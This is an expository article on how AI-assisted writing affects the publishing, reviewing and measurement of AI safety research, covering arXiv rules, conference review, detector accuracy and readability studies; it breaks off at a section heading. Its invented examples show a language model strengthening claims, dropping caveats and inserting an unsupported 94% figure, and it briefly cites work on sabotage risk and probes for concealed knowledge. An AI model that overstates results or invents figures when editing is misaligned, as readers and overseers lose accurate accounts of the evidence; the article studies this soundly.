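# How AI-Assisted Writing Affects the Communication and Evaluation of AI Safety Research

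## How is AI safety research published and checked, and where does AI-assisted writing come in?

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Alignment research is the part that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Much of it now concerns language models, AI systems that are trained on text and can write, edit, summarise and review documents. Alignment researchers also use language models to write up their work. "AI-assisted writing" covers any text that a language model helped to word, from a corrected comma to a complete draft.

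AI safety is a young field, and its publications are scattered. Some papers go through peer review, but much of what people read and act on appears in preprints, company reports or forum posts, which get lighter checks or none before publication. The lack of full review matters more for some kinds of claims than for others.

### Experiment, proof and argument

In an EA Forum essay about automating alignment research, Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. He credits the good record of sciences like physics and biology largely to experiments and to formal methods such as mathematical proof. Without either, researchers can only think about a claim and argue over it. Alignment research involves all three kinds of evaluation.

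- **Empirical work** rests on experiment. For example, researchers whose work appears on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* trained a model on demonstrations of cheating on test cases, using prompts that asked for the cheating, and found that the model did not learn to cheat.
- **Formal work** rests on proof. In the "off-switch game", a mathematical model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, one can prove that a machine unsure of what its user wants has reason to let a rational user switch it off.
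- **Conceptual work** rests on argument alone. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, at a time when no AI system could hold such a debate.

Carlsmith thinks people are fairly bad at judging conceptual work. His evidence is that disagreements in philosophy, futurism and politics persist in a way that disagreements in the experimental sciences mostly do not. He allows that human judgement gives some signal. As models improved, researchers also became able to test some conceptual ideas, such as debate, by experiment. But a safety assessment, an overall judgement of whether an AI system is safe enough to use, stays partly conceptual even if all its evidence comes from experiments, because somebody still has to combine that evidence into an estimate of risk.

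### Who checks a claim, and when

Alignment papers often appear first on arXiv, a free online archive of preprints, which are papers posted before or without peer review. Volunteer moderators check whether a submission fits its subject area and would interest professional researchers. According to arXiv's page for *Volunteer Moderators*, moderators are "not referees" and may screen ten papers in about ten minutes on a typical day. If a paper looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and the paper goes up, after which any checking depends on who happens to read it.

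A minute per paper was never much, and the pile has grown. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, twice as many as two years earlier, and Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, names AI tools as one of the causes. arXiv has put up several barriers in response:

- Since January 2026 first-time authors have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field, as Library Learning Space (2026) reported.
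- Authors who leave unchecked language-model output in a paper, such as citations to works that do not exist, risk a year's suspension, according to CERN Courier (2026).
- Since October an updated limit has applied to how many papers each author may submit, currently two new ones a month.
- In computer science, arXiv takes survey and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them, The Decoder reported.

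These rules address volume, fraud and carelessness. They do not require anyone at arXiv to check whether a paper's conclusion follows from its evidence. The rule on position papers probably affects conceptual alignment work most, since an argument without experiments or proofs can easily look like a position paper to a moderator. If a moderator treats it as one, the author has to get it through peer review first or publish elsewhere.

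Peer review in machine learning happens mostly at conferences. The main ones are ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems). Reviewers read a paper without seeing the authors' names, the authors reply, and a more senior researcher, called an area chair, weighs the reviews. ICLR asks its reviewers whether the paper supports its claims and whether the results are correct, both of which a reader of a safety claim would want checked.

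Reviewers have limited time and sometimes limited experience. ICML requires them to have the research experience of a second-year graduate student and two earlier papers as a primary author, and it aims to give each of them five or six submissions. For its 2026 conference, ICLR (2026) gathered 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers and accepted 5,355 of 19,525 submissions (27.4%), or 39% of those that reached a decision. These counts cover all of machine learning, and reviewers who know the alignment literature are presumably much scarcer. Neither ICLR nor NeurIPS (2026) requires reviewers to read supplementary material, so a reviewer can meet the conference's requirements without opening the code or the data.

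NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers, without the reviewers' names, so later readers can see the objections. A claim may have circulated for months before the reviews appear. ICML, for example, lets authors post a paper on arXiv while it is under review, and the preprint can stay up even if the paper is rejected.

AI companies also publish directly. OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* has the subtitle "Informal updates from the OpenAI team", and Anthropic's blog mixes experiments with tools and evaluations. Before publication, the work is checked mainly by colleagues. Anthropic has sometimes brought in outsiders to review its most consequential documents, which are reports on whether a model could cause a catastrophe. The LessWrong post *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* describes how an internal team and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, each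 reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk.

Outside reviewers can dispute a company's conclusions. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026), which had seen non-public material, wrote in its original review that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. But outside review is optional. A trust with a role in Anthropic's governance may request one, but the blogger Zvi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August 2026 report. Without such a review, outsiders can judge only the published version.

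The last group of outlets is the forums: LessWrong, a general discussion site where much of the field's early thinking appeared; the Alignment Forum, a narrower sister site for technical work; and the EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement. Moderators set rules, including rules about AI-written text, but no referee has to approve a post's argument before it appears. Readers check the arguments in comments and in posts of their own. This can work very well for prominent pieces, but *An alignment journal*, a post setting out plans for a new journal, describes feedback as extremely uneven, with deep expert review often missing for all but the most popular work. It also describes conference reviewers as rushed and weakly motivated. Its writers have a reason to find fault because they are founding a competitor to these outlets, but the workloads at ICML make the complaint about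 rushing easy to believe.

Their project, now called *The Alignment Journal*, began by inviting selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. The founders intend to pay reviewers, probably $500 to $2,000 a paper, and to publish a reviewer's summary of strengths and caveats beside each accepted article. They welcome conceptual arguments that are "precise enough to be wrong". The journal won't cover a good deal of the field, because its editors decline benchmark papers, as well as model evaluations without a theoretical or conceptual advance.

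### From copyediting to full generation

Researchers may have used a language model on the text at any of these outlets, and what the model did matters a great deal. Suppose a researcher has written the following abstract. It and the versions after it are invented. A "probe" is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity.

> We train small language model to hide a password and test if a probe can detects this. Probe finds 41 of 50 cases. We did not try bigger model, and we worry that probe is partly reading the length of the prompt.

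The lightest assistance is grammar correction:

> We trained a small language model to hide a password and tested whether a probe could detect this. The probe found 41 of 50 cases. We did not try a bigger model, and we worry that the probe is partly detecting prompt length.

Every claim is still there, and so is the worry. Next, the researcher asks the language model to rewrite the abstract so that it reads better:

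> We show that a simple probe reliably detects when a language model is hiding information, with 82% accuracy. Future work could extend this result to larger models and control for prompt length.

This version reads more smoothly, but it is worse. It adds the word "reliably" and omits that there were only 50 cases. It describes finding 41 of 50 as accuracy, but that is a detection rate, and accuracy would also count false alarms, which the researcher never reported. It also replaces a specific doubt about the result with a suggestion for future work.

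A third way is to draft from bullet points. The researcher types "small model hides password; probe; 41/50; no bigger models yet", and the language model supplies the rest:

> AI systems may conceal what they know from their overseers. We introduce a probe that detected a hidden password in 41 of 50 cases. Although we tested only a small model, our results suggest that probes could help monitor advanced systems.

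The numbers are right. The last claim came from the language model, and the researcher has to decide whether they believe it. The worry about prompt length is missing because it was not in the notes.

In full generation the researcher supplies a topic and no results:

> We evaluate probes on three families of language models and find that they detect concealed knowledge in 94% of cases.

Unless someone ran that experiment, the 94% figure does not describe a real result. The last two versions are AI-generated text, meaning that a language model produced most or all of the wording. Models do not always make changes like these, and a careful author would catch some of them. An author could truthfully say "I used AI for the writing" about all four versions.

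Help with wording is also separate from help with the research. A language model might have suggested the probe, written the code and run the 50 trials, even if the researcher wrote the whole abstract alone. NeurIPS makes roughly this distinction. Its authors need not document help with spelling, grammar or editing, but they must describe a language model's role in the method if it was important, original or non-standard. For 2026, ICLR instead told authors to disclose significant use of language models in either ideation or writing. The rewritten abstract above would probably need no disclosure at NeurIPS but might well need one at ICLR.

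Writing is easiest to separate from research in empirical work, where an editor can change all the prose without changing a result such as "41 of 50". In conceptual work the argument is the result, so a language model changes the research if it replaces "may" with "will" or adds a sentence to link two paragraphs that did not quite connect, whatever the author asked it to do.

### Clarity, trust and errors

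When a reader has to decide whether to believe a safety claim, such as a company's report that its new model is safe to release, AI assistance could affect their judgement in three ways.

Reviewers need clarity because they have to find out what the company measured and what it inferred. A language model that clarifies a confusing report may make a weak step easier to see, but one that obscures where the evidence ends and the conclusion begins makes the step harder to see, even if the text feels clearer. Clear presentation and sound reasoning are different, and professional reviewers assess them separately. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) has one heading for the adequacy of the information, where METR found the evidence generally clearly represented, and another for analytical rigour.

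Readers have to rely on trust because they cannot rerun most of the experiments. Carlsmith distinguishes judging research by its content from judging it by the process that produced it, and observes that people often have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to get things right. Some of that evidence comes from the colleague's writing. When someone who ran the experiment writes, "We worry that the probe is partly reading the length of the prompt," they are stating their own doubt, and a reader can write to them and ask about it. A language model can produce the same sentence even if none of the researchers has that doubt, and it can also delete a doubt that a researcher does have.

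A language model can introduce errors into a paper, like the 94%, or make a mistaken paper read like a careful one. The second effect matters if reviewers with six papers to read take rough writing as a sign of where to look for mistakes. Language models can also find errors, and the founders of the Alignment Journal think it probably makes sense to give reviewers a report from a specialised AI reviewing service, at $30 to $50 a paper. Whether AI does more to add and hide errors or to find them probably depends on the kind of claim. Another team can expose a mistake in an experiment by repeating the experiment, and a mathematician can find the gap in a proof. If the mistake is in the reasoning of a safety assessment, a reader has to notice it in the text, ideally before the company releases the model.

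## How much scientific writing is now AI-assisted, and how is that measured?

By late 2025, language models were probably helping with the wording of most new biomedical papers, and astronomy seems to have reached the same level at about the same time. Some counts for computer science are lower, but they use a stricter test. In all these counts, "assisted" does not mean that a model wrote the paper.

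### Three ways to count

Few authors declare that they used a language model, so researchers use marker words, mixture models or AI detectors to infer it from the text.

**Marker words** are words that language models use more often than people do, such as "delves". A researcher counts the papers that contain them and compares the count with an estimate of how many would contain them if scientists wrote without AI. This estimate is the weak point because nobody has been able to observe how scientists would write without such tools since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the researcher has to extend an older trend. The estimate will be wrong if people pick up the words from AI text they have read, or if they stop using "delve" because it has become embarrassing.

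**Mixture models** start from samples of human and AI writing. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes how a researcher takes texts from before ChatGPT, has a language model produce counterparts to them, and records how often words occur in each set. The researcher then finds the mix of the two sets that best matches a new batch of papers. If a mix of 80% human and 20% AI text fits best, the estimate is 20%. This works only if the samples resemble what authors get from their own models and prompts, which is a strong assumption. Two teams applied mixture models to computer science abstracts posted on arXiv in early 2024 and got estimates of 18% and 35%.

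**AI detectors** are programs trained on labelled examples of human and AI text. They classify each text individually, whereas the other two methods normally estimate only the share of AI-assisted text in a whole batch. A detector's result depends on whether its training data included text from the model that the author used, and on where its makers draw the line between edited and generated text.

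Early estimates were low. Andrew Gray counted keywords and concluded that language models had helped with at least 1% of articles published in 2023. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues put the share at at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024. Weixin Liang and colleagues, who developed the mixture method, estimated that it was up to 22% for computer science papers by September 2024.

### How accurate is Pangram?

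Most recent counts of individual papers use Pangram, a commercial AI detector that almost never flags text people wrote before language models became common. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that Pangram was the only tool it tested that could keep false positives to 0.5% without losing accuracy. The study's human-written sample contained no scientific papers, though. It consisted of about 2,000 passages from sources such as blogs, novels and résumés, according to Chicago Booth's *Digital inkpot*.

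Later tests did cover science, with much the same result:

- Epoch AI, a research group, tried the June 2026 version on 495 human passages, a third of them scientific. Pangram flagged none.
- Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, submitted 5,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS had published between 2009 and 2018. Pangram flagged one.
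- *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports no false positives on 200 human texts, 50 of which were research abstracts.

Old human texts are easy to find online, so some may have been in Pangram's training data. That would make these rates look a little better than they should.

Pangram misses AI text more often than it flags human text as AI. Epoch AI gave language models five passages by one author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 25% of the scientific imitations, and 48% of those by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, though each model produced only 33. It missed none of the text that models wrote from a plain request with no style to copy.

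Detectors can also miss text from new models. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 versions of language models rewrite PNAS abstracts and trained their own detectors on the results. Detectors trained on rewrites by the version being tested caught nearly all of them. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier versions usually did well, but they caught just 27% of rewrites by OpenAI's GPT-5 and 4% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the two versions whose vocabulary differed most from their predecessors'. Pangram also missed most of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites. A count based on Pangram could therefore fall simply because authors had switched to a newer model.

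Tests on edited text disagree badly:

- Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, had language models polish human-written reviews under instructions to preserve the content. Pangram labelled 3.1% of the results "AI".
- The chairs of the position-paper track at NeurIPS (2026) tried proofreading and light copyediting on passages from ten papers. Pangram flagged none of the results.
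- *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64–80% of abstracts after a language model had made what were meant to be light edits.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the prompts. Saha and colleagues found that a model may add new material if the prompt doesn't tell it to preserve the content, and that Pangram labels the resulting reviews "AI" significantly more often. The cut-offs also differed. The abstracts counted as flagged at a score of 0.5 or higher, while NeurIPS required a score above 0.75. A flag on a recent paper is therefore good evidence that a language model contributed substantially to the wording, but poor evidence that the author supplied no draft.

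*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compares Pangram's labels with human suspicion in 58 cases where authors at ICLR 2026 accused a reviewer of submitting an AI-generated review. Pangram had labelled 50 of those reviews fully AI-generated and two fully human. This agreement is reassuring unless some of the accusers had consulted a detector before complaining.

### From one word to 89% of papers

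Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing*, got much higher figures than the early studies by improving the arithmetic of the marker-word method. They used 1.2 million English-language papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research, and 379 marker words from Kobak's earlier study. The words fit any topic, and some are very ordinary.

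One of them is "these". In December 2025 it appeared in 50% of abstracts, while the trend from 2018 to 2022 pointed to 33%. Let q be the observed frequency and p_human the frequency expected from human writers. Let p_LLM be the frequency among assisted abstracts, and b the share of abstracts that are assisted. The observed frequency is then a weighted average:

> q = (1 − b) × p_human + b × p_LLM

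Solving for b gives:

> b = (q − p_human) / (p_LLM − p_human)

Nobody knows p_LLM, but it cannot exceed 1, because at most every assisted abstract contains the word. Setting it to 1 makes the denominator as large as possible, and so gives the smallest b that fits the data:

> b ≥ (q − p_human) / (1 − p_human) = (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.17 / 0.67 ≈ 0.25

If 250 of 1,000 abstracts are assisted and all of those contain "these", then a third of the other 750, or about 250, contain it as well. The total is about 500, which matches the observation. If language models put "these" in only 70% of the abstracts they work on, 46% of abstracts (0.17 / 0.37) must be assisted to reach the same total.

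A floor based on a single word may therefore be far too low. To raise it, Holzwarth and colleagues counted abstracts that contain at least one word from a set. The 200 rarest marker words gave a floor of only 11%, because many assisted abstracts contain none of them. Adding words that are more common raises the floor towards the true share, because nearly every assisted abstract then contains at least one word from the set and p_LLM approaches 1. But if the set has too many common words, nearly every human-written abstract contains one too. The denominator then shrinks towards zero, and a tiny error in the expected frequency causes a huge error in the estimate.

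The team tried 19 cut-offs, threw out those with large standard errors and kept the highest remaining estimate. The estimates for December 2025 were 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers. For 2025 as a whole, they were 53% and 77%.

The older marker-word figures were lower partly because Kobak and Gray reported the plain gap, q − p_human, which is 17% for the word "these". This gap leaves out assisted papers that would have contained the word anyway and those that don't contain it. For abstracts from 2024, the new method gives 31%, compared with the 13.5% Kobak's team found, although the two sets of papers are not identical. The rest of the increase, from 31% to 68%, happened over the following year or so. Liang's 22% is also from 2024, but it covers a different field and, like any mixture estimate, depends on the prompts and models used to generate the samples.

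Holzwarth and colleagues tested their procedure on simulated papers and recovered the true share to within two percentage points. But the simulation took the human word frequencies as known, so it didn't test the riskiest step, which is predicting how people would have written in 2025 without AI. Surveys offer some outside support. In one by the publisher Wiley, which the team cites, over 70% of respondents in mid-2025 said they used language models for help with writing.

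### A second opinion from astronomy

Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, found a problem with using this method on full papers. When they applied it to astronomy papers using 38 marker words, the estimate for 2025 was 47%. Using ten neutral words such as "galaxy" and "redshift", which there is no reason to expect a language model to favour, they got 51%.

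This happened because papers got longer. The main text of the median paper grew from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word at least once. Saad and Ting did not repeat the test on the biomedical papers, so 89% may still be about right. The 68% for abstracts seems more reliable, since journals usually limit abstract length.

Saad and Ting count marker words relative to the length of the text. Papers from before 2020 show how often astronomers use these words unaided. To find the assisted rate, Saad and Ting searched their 207,111 papers for statements that the authors had used a language model, and found 392. Almost all of these authors said they had used it for grammar, clarity or language editing. Saad and Ting then use a statistical model to estimate what share of papers must resemble the declared ones to explain the overall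 rate of marker words.

In 2025, marker words appeared at 2.6 times their old rate. Dividing that excess by the excess in papers that declared AI use gives a rough estimate of 61% for the AI-assisted share. The full model, which also allows for differences between subfields and ordinary drift in vocabulary, gives 54%, with a 95% interval of 46% to 62%. The corresponding figures were 20% for 2024 and 87% for the first half of 2026.

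Those intervals cover only statistical error, and the assumptions affect the estimates more. Saad and Ting assume that marker words would have kept rising at their pre-2020 pace without AI. If the rise had instead stopped in 2020, the 2025 estimate would be about 80%. They also assume that authors who declare AI use are typical of those who use it without declaring it. If the declared papers contain twice the usual excess of marker words, the estimate rises by 22 points, because more papers, each with fewer marker words, are needed to account for the same total. The lowest estimate from any of their variations was 36%.

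Marker words are also becoming a weaker sign of AI assistance. Assisted papers used them at 3.5 times the normal rate in 2023, but at only 1.5 times by 2026. Use of "delve" has been falling since mid-2024, while use of "underscore" is still rising. Anyone who kept using a fixed list and assumed the words were as strong a sign as before would wrongly conclude that astronomers were using AI less. The 87% figure for 2026 depends heavily on the declared papers, because marker words alone no longer separate assisted from unassisted papers well.

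### More help with the interpretation than with the methods

Traces of language model use are more likely to appear in longer sections, so Holzwarth and colleagues also compared random 255-word samples, about the length of an abstract. This avoids the length problem that Saad and Ting found.

| Part of the paper | Whole section, December 2025 | 255-word sample, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 68% | 67% |
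| Introduction | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 78% | 68% |
| Full paper | 89% | 40% |

Some trace of AI assistance appears in 89% of papers, but in only 40% of passages taken at random from them (bottom row). Even in those passages, a model may have changed only a few words.

The difference between the Discussion and the Methods is large, but some of it could be an artefact of the measurement. The estimate is close to the truth only when nearly every assisted passage contains a marker word, and a list of reagents and doses has little room for such words. Still, researchers plausibly want more help with the Discussion, where they have more prose to compose and less to copy from the lab notebook.

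This matters because the Discussion and the abstract are where authors say what their results mean. In the Methods section of a paper on detecting deception in language models, the researchers might write that they ran 50 trials, which a reader can check against the code or the data. In the Discussion, they might write that the result "suggests" or "demonstrates" that the technique would work on more capable models, and a reader has no file to check that verb against. A language model that improves the flow can also strengthen the claim, much as the rewrite of the probe abstract added "reliably". Holzwarth and colleagues found that assistance is most common in these sections, where such a change would be hardest to notice, but they measured only vocabulary, so their figures can't show how often it happens.

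AI assistance also varies widely by country. For 2025, the estimates were highest for papers whose first author worked in South Korea (85%), China (82%) or Taiwan (80%), and lowest for the United Kingdom (28%). The estimate was 37% for all countries where most people are native English speakers, and 72% for the rest of the world. Translation and language editing presumably account for much of the difference.

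The British figure is unreliable. In 2022, 91% of British papers contained at least one word from the comparison set, and in 2025 the figure was 95%. Because so few papers contain none of these words, small changes in the share expected without AI have large effects on the estimate. If the team had assumed that human usage stayed at its 2022 level instead of continuing to rise, the same formula would have given roughly 44%.

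### Machine-learning papers

The best evidence for computer science comes from *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026), which ran both Pangram and Liang's mixture model on titles and abstracts from arXiv. Pangram flagged 2.7% of ordinary research papers from 2023 and 23.3% of those from 2025. For review papers, a category that included surveys and position papers, the share rose from 7.4% to 43.3%. The mixture model's estimates rose less, to 18.9% of research papers and 28.2% of reviews.

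Elazar and Antoniak also checked both tools on papers from 2020 to 2022, when the estimates should have been close to zero. Pangram flagged nothing, but the mixture model attributed 13.1% of review papers to AI, apparently because review papers already read a bit like language model output. They therefore corrected the model's later estimates downwards.

Elazar and Antoniak's figures for 2025 are well below the 53% that Holzwarth and colleagues found for biomedical abstracts, even though computer scientists took up these tools early. This is probably because Pangram misses a lot of light editing, whereas a marker-word count includes any editing that leaves a trace. A flagged abstract doesn't imply that the paper is AI-generated. When Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full text of 430 papers with flagged abstracts, it flagged only 58% of them.

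Conference submissions show how quickly heavy use has grown. Pangram, an AI-text detector, scanned the 19,490 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, most of them written by September 2025. According to daily.dev's summary of a *Nature* report, 1% were fully AI-generated and 9% contained more than half AI-generated text. The NeurIPS chairs later compared the 2025 and 2026 submissions to two of their tracks. Pangram splits each paper into windows of roughly 250 to 350 words and flags those it classifies as AI-generated.

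| NeurIPS track | At least half of windows flagged | At least 90% flagged | All flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets and benchmarks, 2025 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| The same track, renamed, 2026 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| Position papers, 2025 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| Position papers, 2026 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |

The figures for position papers are remarkable because the 2026 rules allowed AI only for copyediting and similarly minor changes. As a control, the chairs ran Pangram on 159 papers from FAccT 2022, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing where many papers resemble position papers. It flagged fewer than half of the windows in each paper.

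A score of 100% means that Pangram found AI text in every window, not that AI wrote every word. When the chairs cut the position papers into windows of about 100 words, the share of papers with at least 90% of their windows flagged fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. But Pangram also misses more AI text in short windows. It flagged an average of only 91% of the windows in ten papers that ChatGPT had written from scratch. The share of position papers with at least half their windows flagged is more reliable because it changed much less, from 70.5% to 62.3%.

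Some of these might be human papers that a language model had polished. Most of the reviews that Saha and colleagues tested fit into one window, so their 3.1% is an error rate per window. If errors fell at random, a polished paper would almost never have half its windows flagged. But errors may not fall at random, because an author whose style confuses Pangram on one page could confuse it on every page. To explain most of the cases, such a style would have to be very common and have spread a great deal between 2025 and 2026.

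### What the figures imply for alignment research

None of these studies reports a separate figure for alignment research, and none looks at forum posts. Elazar and Antoniak report an AI rate of 15.9% for a category labelled "Safety Research", but this should not be used as an estimate for AI safety. The label comes from OpenAlex, a catalogue covering all academic fields, and they don't say what it includes.

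The NeurIPS tracks are a closer match to safety research. Many empirical safety papers introduce a benchmark or an evaluation, as papers in the datasets track do, and conceptual alignment papers resemble position papers. If alignment researchers use AI about as much as other researchers submitting to these tracks, heavy AI assistance was common in new manuscripts of both kinds by 2026, and more so in the conceptual ones. However, conferences reject most submissions, so the level of AI assistance could be quite different in the papers people end up reading.

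AI assistance could also be more or less common in alignment research than in neighbouring fields. Much of the field works in the United States and Britain, which suggests less use, since assistance in biomedicine was much lower in English-speaking countries. But alignment researchers work with language models every day and have access to the best ones, which suggests more. They may also be better at prompting a model to write in their own style, and Pangram did worst on scientific text when models were prompted this way.

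Even the figures for related kinds of writing are of little use for forum posts and company reports. Forum posts have a different style, and their writers face different rules. A company report can go through a dozen editors, any of whom might use a language model on a section somebody else wrote.

A reader can reasonably assume that a language model was used for some of the wording in an ordinary paper from 2026, but can infer very little from that about any particular claim in the paper.

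## Does AI assistance make papers and reviews clearer?

Language models can fix grammar without changing a claim, as in the lightest edit of the probe abstract. But the first journal to publish figures on its own submissions found that the submissions had become harder to read. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 reviews that the management journal *Organization Science* received between January 2021 and February 2026. All four researchers are editors at the journal, so they could include the papers it rejected, which studies of published work leave out.

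There were 42% more submissions in the 23 months from January 2024 than in the 23 months from January 2022. The number of papers with little or no AI text in their abstracts fell, so papers with more AI text account for the whole increase. Over five years, the abstracts' average reading-ease score fell by 1.28 standard deviations, after barely changing in the decade before ChatGPT.

The editors used Pangram to give each abstract an AI score between 0 and 100%. For a text this short, the score combines Pangram's confidence that a model was involved with its estimate of how much the model wrote, so a score of 40% does not mean that a model wrote 40% of the words. In a check on 230 full manuscripts, papers with high-scoring abstracts usually had high scores throughout, with many exceptions in both directions.

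### What a reading-ease score measures

The score is Flesch Reading Ease, a readability formula that uses only the length of sentences and words. The online appendix to *More Versus Better* gives it as:

> Reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Higher scores mean easier text. Here is an invented safety claim in plain words:

> The probe caught most of the small model's lies. We do not know if it would work on a larger model.

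It has 24 words, 2 sentences and 27 syllables, so it scores 206.835 − 1.015 × 12 − 84.6 × 1.125 = 99.5. The same claim in a more academic style might read:

> The probe successfully identified the majority of deceptive statements generated by the small model, although its generalisation to larger models remains uncertain.

That version has 22 words, 1 sentence and 49 syllables, and scores −3.9. The longer words account for nine-tenths of the difference. An alignment researcher would understand both versions, and "generalisation" would not slow them down.

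Changing the second sentence of the plain version to "We now know for sure it would work on a larger model" leaves the score at 99.5, because the number of words and syllables stays the same. But the passage now falsely presents an open question as settled. The formula also ignores the order of the argument, whether the terms are clearly defined, and whether the conclusion follows.

In a published reply to the study, *In defense of more and better AI in the production and review*, Thiel (2026) objects that Flesch scores reflect Anglo-American preferences for short sentences and common words. She points out that someone trained in the German philosophical tradition might score badly and still have excellent ideas. The economist Hengel once used "readability" and "writing quality" interchangeably in her research, but later called this confusing because text that is easy to understand may not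 be well written, and vice versa.

Gartenberg and colleagues say almost everyone who reviewed their article before publication raised some version of this problem. They answer that the other traditional measures got worse too. But three of those measures also depend on word and sentence length, so they would nearly always move with Flesch. The increases in jargon and in abstract nouns such as "operationalization" are better evidence. Newport, in *Easy is Overrated*, repeats the editors' statement that submissions "have become far harder to read", but nobody in the study timed readers or tested what they understood. The figures show that the prose became denser, which probably makes it harder for most people to read.

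### More specific and less hedged

Some style measures improved. Abstracts with high AI scores used the passive voice less, were more specific, and contained fewer hedges.

The specificity score is crude. It adds points for numbers, statistical results and named methods, but also for words such as "equilibrium", and subtracts them for "some" or "many". The hedging measure counts uses of more than 40 expressions, including "may", "might" and "relatively". It also counts "we argue", which an author can often delete without becoming any more certain.

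In a safety claim, a hedge may be what a reader most needs. Someone deciding whether to rely on a monitor could reasonably act on "our results show that it would catch sabotage" but not on "our results suggest that it would catch sabotage." Yet changing "suggest" to "show" makes the text more direct, as most style guides would recommend, and slightly improves its reading-ease score by removing a syllable. Gartenberg and colleagues acknowledge in an endnote that fewer hedges and more active verbs could be read as overconfidence.

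*SciZoom* (2026) compares machine-learning abstracts from before and after the arrival of language models and reports that hedges fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, a drop of 22.8%. The drop was 31.1% at NeurIPS and 20.7% at ICLR, where many alignment researchers publish. Authors, or their language models, seem to have removed hedges without adding assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform", whose frequency hardly changed.

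The change is small for each paper, about one fewer hedge for every twelve 200-word abstracts. The comparison doesn't separate AI-assisted abstracts from the rest, so fiercer competition for conference places might explain part of the change.

### Did AI use get papers rejected?

Editors at *Organization Science* can reject a paper without sending it to reviewers, which is called desk rejection. They did this far more often to papers with high AI scores:

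| AI score of abstract | Papers | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise | Average reading ease, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% | 0.04 |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% | −0.33 |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% | −0.61 |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% | −1.27 |

The slightly better results for papers at 15–30% could easily be due to chance. The 3.2% is probably too low. Of the 144 papers in the bottom row that went to reviewers, 46 had been neither rejected nor invited to revise, presumably because many were recent and still under review. Among reviewed papers that had received either decision, editors invited 15% of the most heavily AI-written to revise, compared with 23% of the least AI-written. The gap is still clear, but much smaller than in the table.

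Dense prose explains little of the difference in desk rejections. In the editors' statistical model, a paper whose abstract was one standard deviation easier to read was only two or three percentage points less likely to be desk-rejected.

The most informative test compares papers by the same author. If one researcher writes strong papers without AI and another writes weak papers with it, AI use will correlate with rejection even if it has no effect on any paper. To test for an effect, one would check whether the second researcher's papers with more AI text did worse than those with less.

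The appendix to *More Versus Better* compares papers by the same first author, using 2,447 papers from first authors who submitted at least twice. Across different authors, a paper with an AI score of 100% is 25 percentage points more likely to be desk rejected than one with a score of 0. Within the same author's papers, the difference is 5.5 points (standard error 5.8), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

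Thiel thinks this result should have been the main finding. Most of the original 25 points does seem to reflect which authors use AI heavily, but Thiel goes a little too far in concluding that the entire effect does. The standard error of 5.8 gives a 95% interval from about −6 to +17 points, which doesn't rule out a real penalty for AI text. Comparing authors only with themselves also doesn't remove every difference between papers, because someone might turn to a language model when a particular paper is going badly. Gartenberg and colleagues accept that they cannot separate the effect of the tool from the quality of the papers.

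Among papers by the same author, going from 0 to 100% AI text still lowers reading ease by about one standard deviation. AI assistance therefore probably makes an author's prose denser, but the evidence that it gets their papers rejected is weak.

The editors also examined why some authors rely on AI more. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking business schools by their publications in a list of leading journals, and some schools responded by publishing more in them. After ChatGPT, those schools increased their submissions to *Organization Science* more than 48 matched schools did, and the extra papers all had AI scores above 15%. Alignment researchers who post on a forum probably feel less of this pressure, since few universities count forum posts. The rejection rates are therefore weak evidence about the quality of AI-assisted alignment work.

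In *More Versus Better, Part III*, a follow-up essay from the Organization Science AI Task Force, the four editors say that AI does not inevitably lead to worse work. Their own article is an example. They used a language model to outline sections and find better phrasing, then revised heavily by hand, and the result scored 8.8% on Pangram.

### Reviews became denser and said less about data

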